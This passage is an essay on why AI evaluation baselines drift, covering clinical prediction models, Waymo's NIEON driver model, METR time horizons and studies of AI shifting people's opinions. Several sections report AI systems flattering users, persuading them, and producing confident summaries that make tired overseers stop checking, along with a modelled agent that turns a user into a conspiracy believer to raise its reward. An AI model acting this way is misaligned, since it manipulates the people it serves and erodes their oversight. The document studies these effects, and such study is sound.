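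These results assume that doctors respond to a given score in the same way every time. Real doctors might dampen the swings by continuing to treat out of habit, or by noticing that their patients are getting sicker and overruling the score.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) combined real records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems with simulated responses by doctors. The researchers tuned a model to identify 90% of the patients who would die. After one retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly cleared, fell by between 9% and 39%. A new mortality model also lost between 8% and 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already introduced a model for kidney injury, because doctors acting on the kidney warnings had changed who died. When the two models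 ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by between 1% and 28%. The ranges come from different assumptions about how well the treatment works and how often doctors follow the model, and hospitals rarely know either in advance.

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) warns that the more effectively clinicians treat the patients a model flags, the less accurate the model appears. A hospital might respond by switching off a model that was saving lives.

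### Harmful forecasts that look right

The opposite mistake is also possible. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants fewer dying cancer patients to receive radiotherapy, because of its side effects, and so treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who die sooner. But radiotherapy had been helping these patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

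The paper's example has no survival rates, so the ones below are invented. Before the model, everyone got radiotherapy.

| Patients | Surviving six months, before | Surviving six months, after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |

Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, which is the chance that a random survivor had a better score than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, so the model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients have died.

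In the infection example, the AUC would move the other way. Suppose the hospital also has an equal number of patients whose risk is 10% without treatment. Before anyone acts on the score, its AUC is 0.66. Treatment then lowers the high-risk group's risk to 10% as well, and the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than chance, because the two groups no longer differ in risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model self-defeating but beneficial.

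Hospitals also check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated in use has not changed patients' outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to those whose care has changed. A regulator who requires calibration to stay steady may therefore be requiring a model that doesn't help patients. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that treated either everyone or no one before it used the model.

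The gap between forecast and result can still show the effect of using the model, provided the model was calibrated before its introduction and nothing else has changed. That effect is a gain of 20 points in the infection example and a loss of 20 points for patients with fast-growing tumours. The second condition is the constancy assumption again, and it may not hold for long in a busy hospital. Retraining the model also erases the gap, so a hospital should keep the old version and continue calculating its forecasts, though it need not show them to anyone.

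A self-fulfilling forecast can also hide later progress. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They die without ECMO, and the retrained model gives the next such patient a 0% chance. If ECMO improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them will have received the treatment.

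To avoid this, Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. Such a model would give the infection patients a 30% risk without treatment and 10% with it, and retraining needn't confuse the two. But it needs data on similar patients, some treated and some not, for comparable reasons. If doctors treat everyone above the threshold, the hospital must estimate the risk without treatment from a trial, a hold-out set or records that predate the score. The hospital should also log when doctors saw a score and what they did next, because otherwise nobody can later separate the patient's risk from the doctor's response.

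### Answer keys written with the AI's help

For many tasks, no later event reveals the right answer, so evaluators use experts' judgements as the answer key. If the experts could see the AI's suggestions when they made those judgements, the evaluator is partly scoring the AI against itself.

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about each film and is right 85% of the time, while unaided doctors are right 90% of the time. Their mistakes are unrelated. The doctors who write the answer key copy the AI on a share c of the films and judge the others independently. The AI will agree with an independent doctor on 78% of films, when both are right or both are wrong, so its score is

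c + (1 − c) × 78%

| Who wrote the answer key | Score of the AI | Score of an unaided doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent doctors | 78% | 82% |
| Doctors who copy the AI on 40% of films | 87% | 80% |

The unaided doctor is the more accurate of the two but scores seven points lower. In this example, the ranking flips once the doctors copy more than about 15% of the answers.

Developers who train AI on people's approval face a related danger. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) considers agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. Someone who has approved requests all day may begin to accept any plan that reads well. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries that discourage checking, which makes later approvals even less careful. This is a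 position paper that draws on other studies of automation, and it doesn't measure the full cycle. Approval rates may also rise because the agents have improved.

Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose for tired overseers would also help an evaluator. One is to plant known errors in the AI's output. In the example above, independent doctors would wrongly accept 10% of them, while doctors who copy 40% of the time would accept 46% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1). The evaluator can calculate the 40% from the 46% if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

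Another correction is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI's mark on a film from influencing that film's label. It doesn't undo the effects of years of working with the AI, so these labels reflect the judgement of people at the withdrawal baseline.

### A legal standard of care that moves with the AI

Liability law could make unaided work harder to find. A doctor commits malpractice if her care falls below the accepted standard and harms the patient. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue that existing law will therefore require doctors to use AI once it is demonstrably better at diagnosis. Doctor and machine may at first do better together than either alone, but as the machine improves, legal and ethical pressure will push hospitals to leave diagnosis to it entirely. Medical databases will fill with machine diagnoses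 that human doctors can't easily check, and care may get worse. To prevent this, Froomkin and colleagues want to change the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

If Froomkin and colleagues are right, there will be no unaided doctors left to compare with AI, because working without it will have become negligent. But many American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do. Under that rule, doctors have no duty to use a superior AI that few hospitals have adopted, but they might have a duty to use a mediocre one that nearly all hospitals have. Unaided doctors could then disappear without anyone having shown that the AI was better. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a summary of malpractice law that gives less weight to custom and more to whether care was reasonable. Courts that adopt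 it could require doctors to use a superior AI sooner, much as Froomkin and colleagues expect.

Juries may add to the pressure on radiologists to defer to AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. This gives radiologists a reason to defer to an AI they already have, but less reason to acquire one, since a doctor without an AI can't be shown to have ignored it.

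The word "demonstrably" is also a problem, because the demonstration may rely on doctors who have lost skill by using the AI. In the X-ray clinic from the earlier sections, doctors found 79 of every 100 tumours with the AI and 72 when the manager switched it off. An expert witness could truthfully tell a court that these doctors find seven more tumours with the AI, and the court might then expect every doctor to use it. Doctors who had never used it would have found 80, but after the ruling a hospital would hesitate to let anyone work without it. The duty that deskilling helped to create would then prevent the comparison that could expose the error.

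Doctors can still make unaided judgements when they have a duty to use AI. A doctor can write down her own diagnosis, consult the AI and only then decide on treatment. This takes some extra time, but her patient gets the benefit of the AI and the hospital gets a record of what she would have concluded alone. An approved trial of unaided judgement might also be lawful if the patients consent, though a cautious hospital may refuse to run one. A baseline of doctors who have never used AI is much harder to preserve, because under a general duty every practising doctor will have used it.

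The standard would also rise for doctors whose skill hadn't changed. A doctor who finds 80 of every 100 tumours might count as competent today and negligent in ten years. British law instead measures self-driving vehicles against a careful and competent human driver.

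## Using a fixed human standard

Deskilling can lower a standard only if the standard depends on living people. An evaluator can avoid this by recording how well people performed at a certain date, or by building a model of a good human performer, and keeping that description unchanged as a *fixed human standard*.

The manager of the invented X-ray clinic could have kept 100 old films with tumours and a note that her doctors found 80 of them before they had the AI. Let S be this fixed standard, A today's result with the AI and N the never-exposed baseline. Then

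A − S = (A − N) + (N − S)

The error, N − S, is the amount by which never-exposed doctors would have improved since the manager set the standard. If they would have gone from finding 80 tumours to finding 83, the true effect of the AI is a loss of four, because the clinic's doctors find 79 with it. Comparing them with the fixed standard gives a loss of one, which is much closer to the true effect than the gain of seven estimated by switching the AI off.

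### A model driver who never looks away

Automated driving has the most developed standards of this kind. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, tests its software against NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses it.

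One part of the model sets how long a sober, attentive driver takes to respond when another road user does something surprising. The other part determines the evasive manoeuvre. Both draw on data from human drivers. For each scene, the researchers simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the one with the best outcome. This gives the model a small advantage over even an attentive driver, who has to choose without knowing the outcome.

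In a hypothetical case, a car pulls out 30 metres ahead of a driver doing 50 km/h, who can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If she responds after one second, she stops within 26 metres. If she takes 1.5 seconds, she needs 33 metres and hits the car at about 24 km/h. The model driver would avoid this crash with a one-second response time, but a distracted human might not.

Waymo groups its test scenes by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. Its software doesn't have to beat NIEON in every scene, but Waymo expects comparable or better results in each group, so that good results with cars can't hide poor ones with cyclists. The scenes come from human crashes and near-crashes, the company's road tests and its engineers' judgement. They aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the test doesn't produce a crash rate. The test covers only conflicts that somebody else starts.

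In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo reports that its own system avoided 82% of collisions in that role, in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. The 84% measures injury risk and the 82% measures avoided collisions, so the figures don't show that the model driver is better than the software. The late driver in the made-up scene, for example, lowers the risk of injury by braking to 24 km/h but doesn't avoid the collision.

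No human driver performs like NIEON, since everybody looks away from the road at times. Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, defend it as a reasonable benchmark because people ought to be sober and attentive when they drive. Since the benchmark reflects how people should drive, software that passes may save fewer or more lives than expected, depending on how people actually drive. Parts of the model also rely on expert judgement, and Waymo maintains the model that its own software has to be tested against.

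### Crash rates as a moving benchmark

To find out whether driverless taxis make the roads safer, an evaluator has to compare them with the drivers actually on those roads. Waymo itself publishes such a comparison, and the latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
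| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo took the human rates from police records in the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference about 74%. The result for serious injuries corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

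A company's assessment of its own product needs outside checking. In this case, anyone can download the data, which are based on crash reports that US law requires the company to file, and the methods have been peer reviewed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage figures because it compares the mix of crash types across driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. The results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that an earlier Waymo study found, although a mix of crash types can't show how often crashes happen.

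The human benchmark will move as cars improve. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newest cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car (12/14 and 8/10 of the average rates). As such cars replace older ones, an unchanged driverless taxi will appear to lose some of its advantage.

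The benchmark could also move the other way. If drivers came to rely on automatic braking and paid less attention, human crash rates might rise, and the taxi would look better without having changed. NIEON would stay the same in either case. But Waymo can't use NIEON to calculate a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

Location makes a larger difference than the age of the car. On Waymo's benchmark, drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90% below that of San Francisco drivers but only 66% below that of Phoenix drivers. Waymo's rate is currently lower than that of any of these groups, but for a system closer to human performance, the choice of comparison group could decide whether it passes.

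### Careful and competent drivers in British law

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety should be better with them "than it would otherwise be". The first aim compares the vehicles with a type of driver, while the second compares road safety with a counterfactual. The official text lists this requirement as not yet in force, but the government published a draft statement for consultation in June 2026 (Department for Transport, *Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

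The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The department emphasises that this is higher than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, had considered two other standards: a driver who is never at fault for an accident, and anything safer than the average driver. Some people who responded to the government thought "careful and competent" too low for machines. Others feared that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could already save lives.

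The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions. Too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to show whether they meet one, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The draft lists behaviours instead, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete reference, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

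*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as having excellent driving skills. It warns that vehicles that copied an overly careful reference driver would be too cautious to be useful.

What the British standard requires may change even though its wording is fixed. Under the tenth draft principle, comparisons with people should use data on British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. In ten years such drivers may brake later than they do now, because their cars usually brake for them. New data would then lower the standard. The government could prevent this by specifying the year the data must come from.

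A vehicle can also meet the first aim and fail the second. If taxis have an injury-crash rate 82% below the human rate, each taxi mile that replaces human driving removes 0.82 of a human mile's risk, while each one that replaces a train journey adds 0.18 of that risk. Injury crashes increase only if the taxis add more than about 4.6 miles of extra driving for every human-driven mile they replace. Even a small rise in total mileage would cause a net increase in crashes if hardly any of the taxi miles replaced human driving, although Waymo argues that its service would have to raise total mileage by over 80% to do so.

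### Human times and scores in AI tests

Developers of AI models often compare them with people whom somebody tested once. METR's time horizon is the best-known example. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time people needed for the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts the result into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If everyone METR timed had been twice as slow, every t would double, and so would every model's horizon, though the models were the same.

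The people METR timed were mostly skilled professionals with about five years' experience, but they were new to the code, as a new employee or contractor would be. In a small comparison, the software's regular maintainers fixed the same problems 5 to 18 times faster. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A model that could just manage it would have a horizon of 81 minutes by the contractor's time and 5 by the maintainer's. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, so they are useful for ranking tasks by difficulty, but they are a poor guide to whether a model could replace an experienced maintainer.

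METR's human times may also be too short, because they average only successful attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could drop tasks and that most attempts effectively ended after eight hours. If five people would need 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20 hours, only the first two would count, giving a geometric mean of 4.9 hours instead of 8.8. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because professionals know more about the code they work on. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

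Such doubts can determine whether a model counts as human-level. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's human results by finding the task length at which their success curves cross. They cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post interprets this as a sign that the model had roughly caught up with METR's human baselines, which came from people with weak incentives. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method would give 36 minutes.

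Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools, so the times describe unaided work. But anyone who uses AI in her job and puts it aside for a METR task is working at the withdrawal baseline, not the never-exposed one. The difference between the two was probably small when few programmers had used AI for long. The forum post *cyborg evals* argues that it is now too large to ignore, and gives the hypothetical example of a task that took engineers 8 hours in 2024 and takes them 20 today. If engineers had slowed down like this and METR used them to time new, longer tasks, those tasks would look harder than they are. The strongest models would gain the most, because they are the ones that complete long tasks, and progress would seem faster than it is.

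The post proposes comparing people who use the next model with people who use the current one, which leaves unaided people out of the comparison.

METR has measured human times for few of its long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 rely on estimates. People who now work with AI every day may misjudge how long the work used to take, so their estimates could reintroduce the problem that a fixed standard is supposed to avoid. METR also warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

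Other tests use different people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, working with the same tools as the AI. A model could easily beat that group and still fall far short of METR's contractors. A human score therefore means little unless the reader knows whose it is. In a 2025 position paper, Wei and colleagues called for more rigour and openness about human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Anyone reusing a baseline years later would also need to know its date and the participants' previous experience with AI.

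### What a fixed standard costs

A fixed standard goes out of date as the work changes. If the X-ray clinic bought better scanners, doctors never exposed to AI might find 88 of every 100 tumours on the new films. An AI that found 85 would beat the old standard of 80 but still do worse than those doctors. The manager could keep testing on the old films, but that would only measure how well the AI reads films the clinic no longer takes.

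Some work, such as a programmer supervising a dozen AI agents, didn't exist before AI, so there is no earlier record of how well people did it. Even older tasks have a record only if somebody thought to keep one.

A fixed standard also preserves the choice of which humans count, along with those humans' faults. Bail decisions from 2010 would be free of the influence of later algorithms, but an evaluator who used them would keep any prejudice those judges had. The problem would be more serious if the standard were people's values from a particular date.

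How long a fixed human standard stays useful depends on whether the work changes faster than the people doing it. An attentive driver's reaction time will probably be much the same in ten years, so a model of such a driver, like NIEON, could last a long time if its scenes are updated as traffic changes. In software engineering, tasks and tools change within months, and the times people took in 2024 may soon be for work that nobody does. I think a fixed standard is still worth having there, because people who work with AI every day can't supply a better record later, but it should be one of several comparisons.

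### Revising the standard without following the AI

An evaluator should revise a fixed standard when the task has changed, when she finds errors in the standard, or when nearly every system passes. She shouldn't lower it because people now do worse without the AI, or because the AI fails to meet it.

The clinic with better scanners has a good reason to revise its standard of 80 tumours found in every 100. If its manager set the new standard by having her current doctors read the new films unaided, they might find 78. The standard would fall because the doctors had lost skill, even though the new films are easier to read. She can correct for the lost skill by having the same doctors read the old films too. If they find 72 on those, the new scanners reduce their misses from 28 to 22, or by about a fifth. Applying the same reduction to the 20 misses in the original standard leaves about 16,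 so the new standard is 84.

This method uses today's doctors only to measure the effect of the scanners. It assumes that clearer films reduce misses by the same proportion for deskilled doctors as for doctors who have never used the AI. That could be wrong, so a hospital that still has some doctors who have never used it should ask them to read both sets.

It also helps to publish results under both the old and new standards, as METR did. Its revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Readers can see from the two sets of results that this drop came mainly from the new tests, not from new models. But METR could compare only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of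 the older ones. An evaluator who expects to revise a standard should try to keep old systems available.

Those who have to meet the standard shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether to revise it. Under the British Act, ministers must consult groups representing road users, road safety and the industry before they change the safety principles. Both Houses of Parliament must vote on the first statement of these principles, but a revision takes effect after 40 days unless one of the Houses objects, so a government could lower the standard with less scrutiny than it needed to set it. Parliament could more easily notice this if ministers had to explain each revision and report how current vehicles perform under the old version.

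Regulators may also want to raise a standard because machines have met a higher one. They could require every new driverless taxi to be as safe as the safest one already on the road, much as the medical standard of care may rise with AI. This could save lives, but it would only compare machines with each other, and regulators would still need the human standard to know whether the taxis were safer than human drivers.

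## Judging outcomes when AI has changed what people want

A clinic can count the tumours its doctors find, regardless of what anyone thinks of the result. Many other outcomes can be judged only by whether people approve of them, and the AI may have changed what people approve of. An evaluator would face this problem even if they knew exactly what would have happened without the AI.

Patients at a hypothetical clinic used to value talking through their results with a doctor two days later, and now prefer an AI's answer within a minute. The table uses invented numbers to show how they would rate each path out of ten.

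| Path | By earlier values | By values after living with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI | 4 | 8 |
| Without the AI | 6 | 3 |

Patients would favour whichever outcome they had lived with, because the AI changes their values. If it had never come, they would have kept their earlier values and been glad to do without it, by 6 to 4. Patients who have lived with it are glad to have it, by 8 to 3.

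A satisfaction survey would show a rise from 6 before the AI to 8 now. An evaluator can split that gain of two points in two ways:

8 − 6 = (4 − 6) + (8 − 4) = −2 + 4

8 − 6 = (3 − 6) + (8 − 3) = −3 + 5

On the top line, the AI makes care two points worse and the change in values adds four points. On the bottom line, the change in values subtracts three points and the AI makes care five points better. Both calculations are correct and give a net rise of two points, so the survey can't show whether care improved.

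Adding up each row gives 12 for the path with the AI and 9 for the path without it, but comparing these totals assumes that a point means the same to both groups. If people now give high marks more freely, so that one of their points is worth less than 0.4 of an earlier one, the path without the AI has the higher total.

### Options that both sets of values favour

The clinic could also send the result at once and have a doctor phone the next day. Say this scores 7 by the earlier values and 9 by the later ones. It scores higher than both original paths on either set of values, so the manager can recommend it without deciding whose values count. If sending the result by post after a fortnight scores 2 and 1, she can also reject that option without deciding.

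These four options make six pairs, and the two sets of values agree on which option is better in five of them. They disagree only about the original pair, with the AI or without it, which is the comparison the manager wanted to make. Relying on agreement therefore gives only a partial ranking. If the clinic can't afford the phone calls, the manager is left with the original pair, and the partial ranking doesn't help her choose between them.

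### Evidence that AI shifts people's judgement

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had set the assistant to argue for one side and did not tell the participants. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

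People might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, so the researchers also surveyed their opinions afterwards. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The two assistants moved opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Most people didn't notice the slant. Even when the suggestions contradicted their own view, only 30% called them unbalanced.

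To avoid committing people to a position before the task, the researchers waited until the end to ask what they had thought beforehand. The assistants had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. An evaluator who wants to know patients' earlier values therefore can't rely on their memories and needs a record made at the time.

The effect has since appeared on more divisive subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

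People can also absorb an AI's bias gradually, as Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

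New participants then judged each set themselves, saw the program's answer and could change their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the program, 50.7% in their first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. These figures count the answers they gave before seeing the program's answer for that set, so they were not simply deferring to it. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow.

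Glickman and Sharot could call this shift an error because they knew how many sets were sad. They also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgement, so AI influence isn't bad in itself. But when patients come to prefer speed to conversation, nobody can check the new preference against a known answer in the same way.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues on chatbots that flatter their users. Flattery made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, but it also made them trust and prefer the chatbot more. A developer who measured only approval would have recorded an improvement and missed the worrying shift in users' judgement.

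### Momentary and lasting shifts

Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session as the writing task, so their results can't show how long the change lasted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

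In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Shift straight afterwards | Shift months later | 95% confidence interval, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Most of the AI's effect was short-lived, but a small part lasted. If the lasting parts added up, seven conversations about the same policy would leave a shift as large as the immediate effect of one (7 × 1.9 = 13.3). The study doesn't show that they add up, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade people.

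A temporary shift can still have permanent results. In another of the experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had already received the money. A vote or a decision about surgery could also have lasting results after the shift that led to it has faded.

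A survey of people who use an AI every day measures momentary and lasting shifts in what they want together. An evaluator could separate the two by having people stop using the AI for a few months and then asking what they want. But this would still show only what people want after giving up the AI, not what they would have wanted if they had never used it.

People can also change their opinions without changing their values. Someone who learns that a policy costs twice as much as she thought may oppose it for the same reasons she once supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. If the claims were true, people's later judgements might be better informed, but false claims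 were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. An evaluator should therefore correct any false claims and ask people again before treating a changed opinion as a preference shift.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem in general terms. Researchers usually model an AI agent as taking actions that change the state of the world, with a fixed reward function to score each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which the agent's actions can also change. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. If s is the state of the world and a is the action, a person with state of mind θ would score a plan π lasting H steps as

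EU_θ(π) = E[ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

where E means the expected value if the agent follows the plan. If one plan is best for every state of mind the person could reach, it doesn't matter whose preferences count. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous", like the choice between the clinic's two paths.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later exposure at +100. An agent that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible shift from one to the other. If people would give higher average scores after the shift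 than they ever could without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the shift.

The table compares eight rules for choosing whose preferences count. Its last column applies each rule to the clinic's two paths, assuming that patients begin with their earlier values, would keep them without the AI, and change them soon after the AI arrives.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness | Choice for the clinic |
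|---|---|---|
| Those people hold at each moment | Favours making people easier to please | AI |
| Those people hold at the end | Ignores every earlier objection | AI |
| Those people hold at the start | Can lock people into their first views | No AI |
| Those people would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better ones | No AI |
| Those people hold at each moment, if the plan leaves their development unchanged | May forbid nearly everything | No AI |
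| Those people hold now, looking one step ahead | Misses later harm | No AI |
| One privileged set | Somebody has to choose it | Depends on the set |
| All that people could reach, with a veto for each | Often allows only inaction | No AI |

Some of these rules resemble current practice. Carroll and colleagues compare the first to recommender systems trained on long-term engagement, and the second to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers.

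Judging outcomes by the preferences people hold at the start can still leave a reason to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition will turn him into an unhappy poet and keep him at it. The rule also depends on when the clinic first records patients' values. If the manager first surveys patients three years after the AI arrived, their "starting" values are an endogenous baseline, meaning one the AI has already influenced, and the rule now favours the AI.

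An agent that looks only one step ahead won't run long campaigns of persuasion, but it may still use clickbait, which pleases people at first but later makes them trust the site less. An agent that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, but it would also have time to benefit from changing people.

The rule that gives every set of preferences a veto accepts a plan only if

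EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ

and then picks an accepted plan that no other accepted plan improves on for some θ without being worse for another. The phone calls pass, because they score 7 against 6 and 9 against 3. The AI alone fails, because the earlier values give it 4 against 6.

This rule favours whatever counts as doing nothing. In a clinic that already has the AI, doing nothing could mean leaving it on. Switching it off would then fail the test, because it scores 3 on the later values, against 8 for leaving it on. So the rule forbids the clinic from either introducing the AI or removing it.

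The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is acceptable. Bob's scores could equally describe a man who hates his first run and then comes to love running, and many people would be glad that somebody had pushed him. Carroll and colleagues note that retelling an example this way can reverse our intuitions without changing any of the numbers. They also assume that the designer knows all the reward functions and how they change, which no real evaluator does.

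### Estimating how preferences would have changed anyway

Two of the eight rules require an evaluator to know how preferences would have developed without the AI. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to estimate this "natural" shift. Ideally, it would be how preferences change when people can see everything on offer and choose freely. Since nobody can do that, the researchers instead use the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random.

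Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model then simulates how the same users' tastes would change under a different recommender, including one that recommends at random. The researchers tested it on simulated users because they could check its estimates against those users' true tastes.

A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes it had produced in users. The same recommendations scored −1.09 when judged by the tastes users would have developed naturally. The researchers trained another recommender with a penalty for departing from users' original and natural tastes. It scored 5.28 by the tastes it produced and 4.57 by the natural ones, so engagement was somewhat lower but the recommendations suited users' natural tastes much better.

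The method's estimates were less reliable than its ranking. Judged by users' natural tastes, the unpenalised recommender scored +2.05 with the learned model of their psychology, but −1.09 with their true psychology. The method still ranked the penalised recommender higher. With real users, researchers could not have looked up their true tastes to find the error.

The method also assumes that researchers know how tastes lead to choices, and it works best with records from many different recommenders. If everyone has used the same system for years, the records contain little information about how people would behave without it.

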